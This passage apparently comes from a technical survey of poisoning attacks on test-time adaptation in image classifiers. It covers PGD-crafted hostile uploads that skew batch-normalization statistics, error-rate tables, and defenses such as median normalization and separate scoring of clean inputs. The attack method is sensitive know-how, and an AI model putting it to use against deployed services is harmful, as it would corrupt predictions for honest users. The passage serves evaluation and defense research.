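2. Use PGD to alter some pictures so that the copy gets them wrong. At the same time, keep the statistics of their features close to those of clean pictures, so that the harm carries over to other users' pictures.
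3. Upload the altered pictures and use the new predictions to update the copy.

Step 2 has two versions. In one, the attacker makes the network spread its prediction evenly over all the wrong labels, which causes large updates in methods that reduce uncertainty. In the other, the attacker makes the network confident in one wrong label, which gets past methods that ignore uncertain inputs.

The table below gives error rates, in percent, on benign users' pictures when hostile batches are spread evenly through the stream. The attack columns give the error under the most damaging of the attacks Su and colleagues tried, which included earlier attacks adapted to the same limits.

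| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed model) | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| TENT | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

Wu and colleagues' attack raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7% to 26.0% without its privileged access, which supports the claim of exaggeration. But the new attack raised it to 73.9%, far above the fixed model's 43.8%, so simple adaptation methods aren't safe even when the attacker is limited. CoTTA and ROID were much more robust. Su and colleagues attribute this to the methods' moving average of past weights, which a single batch can't change much. On ImageNet-C, all four methods still made fewer errors under attack than the fixed model did.

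The limits also differ in how much they hamper the attacker. When Su and colleagues gave their attacker the live weights, TENT's error rate under the same attack was 73.6%, no higher than with the copy. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps little if the service returns detailed predictions, but it may help more if the attacker gets no feedback. When Park and colleagues' attacker could see the clean inputs but had only the original weights, targeted attacks on TENT succeeded 53.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% with the live weights.

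*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies the restricted attacker in a setting where many users' devices adapt their own models and regularly merge the updates. The attack reduces accuracy even though the attacker can't see the other users' inputs or the current model. Merging more often makes the attack stronger because the poisoned updates spread more often.

### Limiting the influence of a few inputs

One defense is to rely less on the batch. Wu and colleagues mixed the two sets of statistics:

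mean = τ × (training mean) + (1 − τ) × (batch mean),

and did the same for the variance. In the example with nine pictures, if the training mean is 5 and τ is 0.6, the attack moves the mean to 6.6 instead of 9. The dogs at 7 and 8 are safe, but the one at 6 still becomes a cat, and the attacker can send a more extreme picture. On ImageNet-C, this setting, together with an adversarially trained base model, cut the success of targeted attacks to about 20% when a tenth of the batch was hostile. It cost no accuracy on corrupted images. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker with more hostile inputs can still succeed.

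Su and colleagues looked at what the sturdier adaptation methods have in common, then added those features to plain uncertainty reduction one at a time. The error rates on CIFAR-10-C, in percent, were:

| Defense | Confident wrong labels | Uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Learn only from confident inputs | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Also require the same answer on randomly altered copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
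| Also use a moving average of the weights | 20.2 | 19.8 |

The result in the last row is about as good as TENT's without an attack. But Su and colleagues used the same two attacks throughout, and neither was designed to get past the altered copies or the moving average. The filter in the second row is also weaker than it looks against an attacker who expects it. Park and colleagues found that most of their hostile inputs produced confident predictions. Hostile inputs made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterward.

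Park and colleagues' defense, MedBN, replaces the mean in batch normalization with the median. They prove that changing a single value can move the mean by any amount, but an attacker who controls fewer than half the values cannot move the median outside the range of the clean ones. In the example, changing a 9 to a 45 leaves the median at 5, and the network labels all eight clean pictures correctly.

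The theorem doesn't guarantee correct labels. An attacker who controls four of the nine pictures can push the median up to the largest honest value, and the network then labels every honest dog a cat. MedBN also still calculates the variance by averaging squared distances, so a single extreme value can inflate it without limit. With the 45 in the batch, the normalized value of the dog at 7 falls from 0.77 to 0.15 even with the median. If the network required a value above 0.5 to answer "dog," the attack would still work. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defense but greatly reduced accuracy.

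They tested MedBN with Wu and colleagues' attack on batches of 200. For a service that only recalculates the normalization statistics, the results in percent were:

| Test set and hostile share | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 20% | 83.9 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, 20% | 91.8 | 2.8 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
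| ImageNet-C, 10% | 97.8 | 0.4 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

The median helped less against indiscriminate attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, it cut the error rate under attack from 31.0% to 22.3%, still well above the 15.2% without an attack. The success rate of targeted attacks rose with the share of hostile images, reaching 38.3% when 80 of the 200 images were hostile.

The attacker in these tests knew about the defense and used medians when computing the hostile inputs. Park and colleagues also tried an attack designed for MedBN, which keeps the median of the hostile inputs close to that of the clean ones. Against TENT with MedBN, this attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, while the plain attack succeeded 18.4% of the time. As with DENT, the adaptive attack was probably too weak to test the defense well.

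Gradient attacks may also underestimate the harm an attacker could do here. A median depends on only one or two values, so slightly changing most hostile inputs doesn't move it, and the gradient is little help to the attacker. An evaluator could replace the median with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as BPDA does for cleaning steps, or search without gradients.

### Scoring clean and hostile inputs separately

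The one-round game doesn't measure this kind of harm because the attacker may alter every input, and the referee gives a single score for the whole batch. Suppose 500 of the photograph service's 10,000 uploads are hostile. Last month's model mislabels all 500 but gets 90% of the 9,500 clean ones right. After an update on the batch, the service gets 60% of the hostile pictures right, but only 85% of the clean ones. Robust accuracy on the hostile pictures has risen from zero to 60%, but the service now labels 8,375 pictures correctly, down from 8,550, and all the added errors are on honest users' pictures.

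For a mixed batch, the referee should therefore fix the share of inputs that the attacker controls and report accuracy on the clean and hostile inputs separately. The clean score needs its own attack, in which the attacker chooses the hostile inputs H to

maximize the error of Γ(F, D, C and H) on C.

This test scores the adapted model only on clean inputs, so the attacker has no reason to keep changes to the hostile inputs small unless the service screens its uploads. Evaluators should repeat the test with several proportions of hostile inputs and compare each result with the accuracy of the base model F on the same clean inputs, to see when adapting becomes worse than leaving F unchanged.

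Average accuracy can also hide a targeted attack. If an attacker causes the model to misclassify one chosen picture in every batch of 200, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, so evaluators should report the success rate of targeted attacks separately. If the service keeps the model's updates, they should also continue to score clean inputs for several batches after the attack stops.

Some of the earlier defenses already limit this harm. Hostile uploads can't influence the model under plain retraining that ignores the batch. Rejectron's theorem also covers mixed batches, but its limits don't tighten when the attacker controls only a few uploads. In the earlier example with at most 760 wrong answers, 500 hostile pictures could in principle cause all 760 on clean pictures. TLDR trains on the received pictures, so it needs the separate clean score. In the attack that Palumbo and colleagues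 designed for TLDR, the attacker alters each picture only to get that picture mislabeled, not to cause errors on other pictures.
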